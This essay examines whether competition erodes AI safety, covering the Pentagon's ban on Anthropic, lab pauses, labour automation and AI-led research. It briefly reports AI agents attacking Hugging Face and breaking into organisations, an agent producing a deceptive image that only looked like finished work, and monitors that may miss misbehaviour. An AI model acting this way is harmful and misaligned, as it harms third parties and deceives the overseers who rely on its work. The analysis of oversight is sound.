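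On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Because this law covers interference by "any person", the majority didn't think the government had to show bad intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

The evidence in the case concerned both the contract and the model. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

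The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after handing it over. But the majority decided that the way Anthropic trains Claude could still constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The judges also concluded that the ban came from Anthropic's refusal to accept one contract term, not from its campaigning on AI safety.

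The Pentagon had planned to end all its dealings with Anthropic by 30 September. In mid-November the ban was still in force, and Anthropic was still contesting it. Contractors have to remove Claude from their Pentagon work only if an official tells them to in writing.

### Whether the ban was selection against stricter AI

The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's model, Claude, because of limits on what people could do with it, and some of those limits came from Claude's training. To that extent, the Pentagon selected against side-constraints. This would spread less restricted AI only if Claude's replacement had looser limits. The Pentagon has an obvious reason to ask its next supplier to accept the term that Anthropic refused. But a developer could accept that term and still sell a model that refuses some orders, which would leave the soldiers using it no better off.

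It is less clear that the Pentagon was selecting for AI that is harder to control. An officer whose AI refuses an order would call Claude uncontrollable. The Pentagon wanted a model that obeyed it more fully, as Boudry expects armies to want, so it was selecting for obedience to the buyer.

The case better fits the claim about racing. A developer that limits autonomous weapons makes it harder for an army to hand decisions over to machines. If the army can switch to a more willing developer, the limit delays it only until the switch is complete. This could matter a great deal for flash wars, even if every weapon follows orders until something goes wrong.

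The ban also makes a safety limit far more expensive than ordinary competition between companies would. Suppose a developer earns 5% of its income from the armed forces and another 20% from companies that also supply them. If the armed forces buy from someone else, the developer loses 5%. If they also forbid their suppliers to deal with the developer, it could lose up to 25%. Judge Lin objected to this second kind of pressure.

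National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling could let the government use a law meant for hostile suppliers against any American company whose restrictions get in its way. Other developers deciding whether to train their models to refuse certain military tasks now have to consider the risk of a ban.

Still, Anthropic kept its limits, and on 19 November it completed the largest stock market launch on record, raising $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Losing one powerful customer didn't drive a stricter AI model out of the wider market. But it could drive such a model out of the armed forces, and a limit on autonomous weapons does little good if only civilians buy the models that have it.

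### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI slowed down twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments that had shown the growing risks, the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

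OpenAI also began to rewrite its safety framework and monitor its models more closely. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that figure applied to all of OpenAI's work, the company would get about a sixth less out of its processors than a rival with the same equipment and no monitoring. CAIS expects companies with this kind of disadvantage to lose out to competitors.

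OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In September it paused again, this time for both training and evaluation of its most capable models. TechCrunch linked this pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The second pause suggests that the improvements OpenAI made in August weren't enough.

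In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they give no figure. They also complain that they have to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. In the two-player game about armies, each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does. A company that stops without knowing what its rivals are doing either isn't behaving like a player in that game or believes its own risk is much higher than the game assumes.

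A company whose agents have just attacked another business faces possible lawsuits, new laws and angry customers, so stopping may be in its interest even if its rivals carry on. An airline that grounds its aircraft after a crash hasn't shown that it would resist pressure to skip maintenance in a normal year. OpenAI's pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent a company from reacting to danger, but they are weaker evidence that it would act before anything had gone wrong.

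Some of the changes lasted longer than the August pause. On 18 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. In it, the company says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and that these requirements slow its releases. It cites pauses in training and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of how it is "pacing" its work.

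### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also paused some work that summer. At the end of August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had earlier broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, so the pause resembles what OpenAI did.

By contrast, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Amodei describes the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), along with other voluntary steps Anthropic has taken and principles for AI laws. He says that no safety incident caused the delay, and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

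Anthropic is using the time to improve its security and to make the model behave as intended more reliably. It has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer, and is moving more than 100 other employees as well, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

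Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial". If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half its lead. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine its internal data. METR estimated that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

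The actual loss of time is probably smaller, because Anthropic's smaller experiments have continued and will recover some of it. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise doesn't fit well with the idea that investors quickly punish caution. A company that has just raised $81 billion can also withstand a delay more easily than one that needs a new model to pay its bills.

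Google did not slow down, releasing four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei. If customers switch to Google as a result, Anthropic will have lost business by being cautious.

The delay counts against the strongest version of CAIS's claim. Anthropic had no legal duty to wait, its February policy allowed it to continue, and by Amodei's own account it can't be far enough ahead to wait comfortably. The company behaved better than its written promises required, so they are a poor guide to how well or badly it will behave.

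### Calls to slow down together

Amodei had argued for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's dangers worse. He had two reasons for speaking up then. AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, which might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly AI agents could behave. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his plan:

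1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked development.
3. Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where they can, despite the difficulty of checking whether everyone keeps their word.

Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy but need not delay any models. Agreeing to slow down would be a much bigger sacrifice, and none of these pledges commits a company to it.

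Outside evaluators could still make later restraint easier. OpenAI says it doesn't know what standards its rivals follow, and evaluators working inside each company could tell it. This works best if they look for the same things at every company and can publish what they find. METR's report on Anthropic is a good sign, since it discloses how quickly the company's development is speeding up, which a company might have preferred not to advertise.

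Amodei wants to slow AI development just enough for safety work to keep up, though it is difficult to judge how much is enough when a rival state's progress is partly secret. He thinks stopping altogether would be wrong, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

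In late September the American government made two smaller moves. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks, according to Axios. The channel could help prevent a false alarm from turning into a war, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow its AI development.

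Employees can also apply pressure. Their letter *Pacing the Frontier* can't bind a company, but a company that needs scarce researchers has a commercial reason to read it. Amodei says he uses this kind of pressure too. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies often become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He calls this a "race to the top".

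In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has to be one of the leaders to influence its rivals, so it races towards superintelligence and encourages them to race too. He thinks this may be worth it if Anthropic's safety practices are good enough, but that they are still far from good enough. If he is right, Anthropic has raised the standard of caution but also sped up the race.

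### From voluntary steps to rules

By November both companies wanted rules for everyone. Amodei proposed that Congress require companies to assess a model's risks before training it, and let the authorities block models that reach certain levels of ability without better safeguards. He also wants to limit how quickly companies can use AI to build AI. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its most advanced new models for research on their successors, except for safety work. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker.

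Anthropic voluntarily waits about a sixth to a quarter as long as its chief executive would like the law to require. The obvious explanation is that a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind, whereas a law would delay its American rivals just as much. This is a small-scale example of CAIS's argument, because competition hasn't eliminated the waiting period but seems to have kept it short.

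A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new level of ability. For the first level, they would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing. OpenAI argues that such standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

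The proposal depends on being able to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI favours *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI has published figures, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that they are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step. A company could therefore improve its model's reasoning a great deal without appearing to get closer to the limit. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't check the figures, and that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

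Critics suspect that such rules would protect established companies, and the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam expects those companies to write them. We would expect a company to ask for a law if it were caught in a collective action problem, but also if it wanted to keep out competitors. The details of the law would help to tell these motives apart. For example, a 90-day wait that applies only to the largest developers would burden Anthropic more than a start-up.

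### What would count as restraint that survives competition

None of the steps that companies took in 2026 binds them for long, and they differ in how much they tell us about competition:

| Step | Cost to the company | Did an incident prompt it? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training | Yes, in part | Ended that month |
| OpenAI's September pause | Unknown, but "real" according to OpenAI | Apparently | OpenAI still listed pauses among its methods in November |
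| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks | No, according to Amodei | Until January or later |
| Pledges to admit evaluators | Some secrecy | Partly | METR had examined Anthropic's data by November |
| White House accord | Little, unless auditors find fault | It followed the summer's incidents | Too new to judge |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's term | Military contracts | No | Still contesting the ban in November |

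Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's term is the clearest case both of a company keeping a limit under pressure and of a customer rejecting an AI model because of its limits. A developer can keep its principles and still be replaced by one that has none. To know whether restraint has survived, we have to look at which models people use as well as how their developers behave.

The best evidence that a single company keeps its safeguards under pressure would be a precaution that hurt its business but that it kept after a rival had taken advantage. The company would need to have adopted the precaution without an accident prompting it, and maintained it after the publicity had faded and customers had started to leave. It would also help if outsiders could confirm the precaution, because a company that announces a pause may carry on with much of the work. We hear about the safeguards companies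 add more often than those they quietly abandon, so a list of well-publicised pauses will make the industry look more careful than it is.

If Congress instead imposed a waiting period and every company obeyed, people would be safer, but we would learn little about whether voluntary restraint works. CAIS could fairly say it had already recommended this kind of remedy.

Anthropic's delay may provide a better test in January. If the company has made the improvements it wanted by then, it can start training on schedule, which would show only that it could wait six weeks. We would learn more if its security still weren't good enough and a rival had just released a better model. Another delay would then be strong evidence against CAIS's claim. If Anthropic started training anyway, as its February policy would allow, it would be doing what CAIS predicted.

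## How far AI has displaced human work and decisions

Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that natural selection favours AIs over humans. The sign is ambiguous, because AI can do a task without anyone losing a job, and humans can stay in control even when people lose their jobs. For example, a translator who corrects machine translations still has work. If her agency dismisses her and keeps the software, the agency's owner can still cancel the subscription.

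### Tasks

In 2025 CAIS and Scale AI tested how much freelance work AI agents could do from start to finish. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They threw out projects they couldn't test fairly, added a few from elsewhere, and ended up with 240. Each includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the work a professional delivered. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

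An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

Manus, the best of the first six agents, scored 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it did better on cheap projects than on expensive ones. Some failures were crude, such as when one agent delivered an eight-second video to a client who wanted eight minutes.

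The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is limited evidence of their reliability because almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about as often. The researchers rechecked every success, so they probably didn't pass much bad work, but they may have rejected some good work.

By July 2026 the scores were much higher, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. CAIS also tried using an AI judge, which was far too generous to the two newer models it assessed:

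| Agent | Spending limit per project | Passed by human judges | Passed by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | $30 | 2.5% | No figure |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | No figure |

The best score rose sixfold in less than a year, and these results predate GPT-6 Astra. But CAIS also improved the test conditions, giving the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Some of the improvement may come from this help rather than from better models. Customers could set up the same help, though, so the whole improvement still counts as progress in automation.

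AI can cost more than a person even for tasks it is able to do. If Fable 5 used its full $150 limit on every project, a client would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. The actual cost would be lower if many projects used less than the limit, or if clients gave the AI only the kinds of work it does well. Clients can't identify that work just by choosing short projects, because CAIS found that agents did no worse on projects that took professionals longer.

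One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. The picture would have impressed anyone who looked at nothing else. This fits Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems can spread by seeming useful, but the index doesn't measure how often such work misleads real clients.

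The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or belonging to a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions. For an architect, for example, getting a clear brief is one of the harder parts of the job.

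### Jobs

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same US Census Bureau question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed the data in August 2026. The figures are weak evidence about displacement, because they count a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has replaced its accounts department with AI.

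In a study published in August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. In an update a year later, they put employment in this group 19% below that of its peers. They found no widespread displacement among workers as a whole.

Remote work may explain part of this gap. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so they are also among the easiest to do from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting next to experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff rarely come in may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Young people would then lose out in the same occupations even if AI had never improved. Looking at exposed jobs that people still do in an office could help separate the two causes. If young workers had fallen just as far behind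 in those jobs, remote work would be a poor explanation.

Freelance markets respond faster, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better one, so clients seem to be giving more weight to price and less to a freelancer's background.

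Beginners have suffered most here too. Upwork has acknowledged that AI is reducing contracts worth $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Entry-level projects on the platform fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, so some of the decline may not be due to AI.

Freelancers are losing work to AI systems that fail most of the Remote Labor Index. A test of professional quality can underestimate how much work people lose, because clients don't always need work that good. For example, a café owner who used to pay $80 for a poster may make a worse one with a chatbot and be happy with it.

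AI also creates work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe this, but Huxiu's less favorable account partly supports it. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings in that category rose by about 65%. Not every beginner benefits, since nearly half of the AI-related computing projects require expert experience.

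### Decisions in AI development

A company that replaces its illustrators with AI can still decide which AI to use. Hendrycks's argument depends more on who shapes the AI itself. He expects humans to have less influence over how AIs behave once AIs run the development of new AIs.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did not reach AL5 on any of the work.

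Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. In the freelance tests, CAIS's AI judge passed 2.3 to 2.9 times as many projects as human judges did. If Anthropic's models overstated Claude's share by the same factor, Claude would lead 9–11% of the work. That is only an illustration, because deciding who led a task is different from judging a floor plan. A constant bias couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%.

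The index counts work, but some pieces of work matter much more than others. Suppose Claude runs 1,000 experiments to find the most efficient way to train its successor, and one person decides that the successor must ask permission before spending money. Claude did nearly all the work, but the person made the decision that matters most for human control.

AI also does much of the supervision. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. People can still set the rules for these monitors, but they depend on the monitors to notice when something is wrong. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the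 agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot.

### Why research has sped up less than the automation figures suggest

By June Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, but people couldn't review it fast enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which describes how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

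$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code, 20 reviewing it and 40 on everything else. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 64 days and the speed-up is about 1.6. If the AI also produces so much code that reviewing it takes twice as long, the project takes 84 days and the speed-up is about 1.2.

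In this example, competition might also do harm by pushing the company to drop the review altogether. That would cut the project from 84 days to 44. The company would gain far more speed than it did from automating the coding, but people would no longer check what the AI had written.

Anthropic's progress has accelerated far less than Claude's share of the work has grown. METR estimates that the pace has roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration, according to conclusions Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The comparison with Claude's share is loose because METR's estimate covers a different period and measures how capable the models are rather than how much research people finish.

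In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. This limit may be why progress hasn't accelerated more, but it may not last. According to Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

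Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help rivals go faster. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology complains in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

### What automation shows about selection

Automation shows that someone found AI cheaper, better or more convenient for a task. If "selection favours AIs over humans" means only this, the evidence supports it for some tasks. But Hendrycks argues that selection favours *selfish* AIs, and here his argument becomes circular. He writes that when an AI automates a task and leaves someone jobless, this is "often selfish behavior without any intent". If taking someone's job makes an AI selfish by definition, job losses are not evidence that AIs are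 selfish in any more worrying way.

A technology can be selfish in this sense and still do what its users want. Automatic lifts spread at the expense of lift operators, but they still take people to the floor they choose.

Job losses alone don't support the prediction that competition favours AI that is hard to control. If 100 firms each replaced ten bookkeepers with AI agents, a thousand people would lose their jobs whether the agents reported their mistakes and stopped when told to, or hid their mistakes and had made themselves almost impossible to remove. Only the second case would support the prediction.

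A defender of Hendrycks could reply that lifts automated only one job. Mazeika and colleagues make a similar point about calculators. People who did sums for a living could learn work that calculators couldn't do, but an AI with general abilities might learn the new job too. This is a good reason to expect AI to displace more people than earlier machines did. That displacement could also contribute to enfeeblement, or reduce the public's influence over governments that no longer need workers. But neither effect requires the AI to be selfish in any stronger sense.

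### What would show a loss of control

The most direct measure of control is how often people succeed when they try to correct, overrule or withdraw an AI system, and how hard it is to do so. If these attempts failed more often or became harder with each generation of models, humans would be losing control, even if employment was steady. Humans would still be in control of systems that did most of the work as long as those attempts remained easy. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is one case in which people rejected a new model and the decision held.

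*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human oversight. The number of subversion incidents would be a better measure of how far AI has displaced human decisions than the share of work Claude leads, but it would miss a company whose staff approved everything without reading it.

A company could test whether people still make its decisions by planting mistakes. Suppose its AI agents propose 1,000 changes to the next model every week, and human reviewers reject ten. The agents may be very good, or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. To find out, the company could secretly add 50 proposals with known faults. If the reviewers catch 45, people are still making the decisions, but if they catch only five, the agents are making most of them, even if people are formally in charge.

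The company could also switch off its agents in one department for a week to test whether it has a real choice about keeping them. It would have that choice if the staff could do the essential work themselves or bring in another system, but not if the department stopped functioning.
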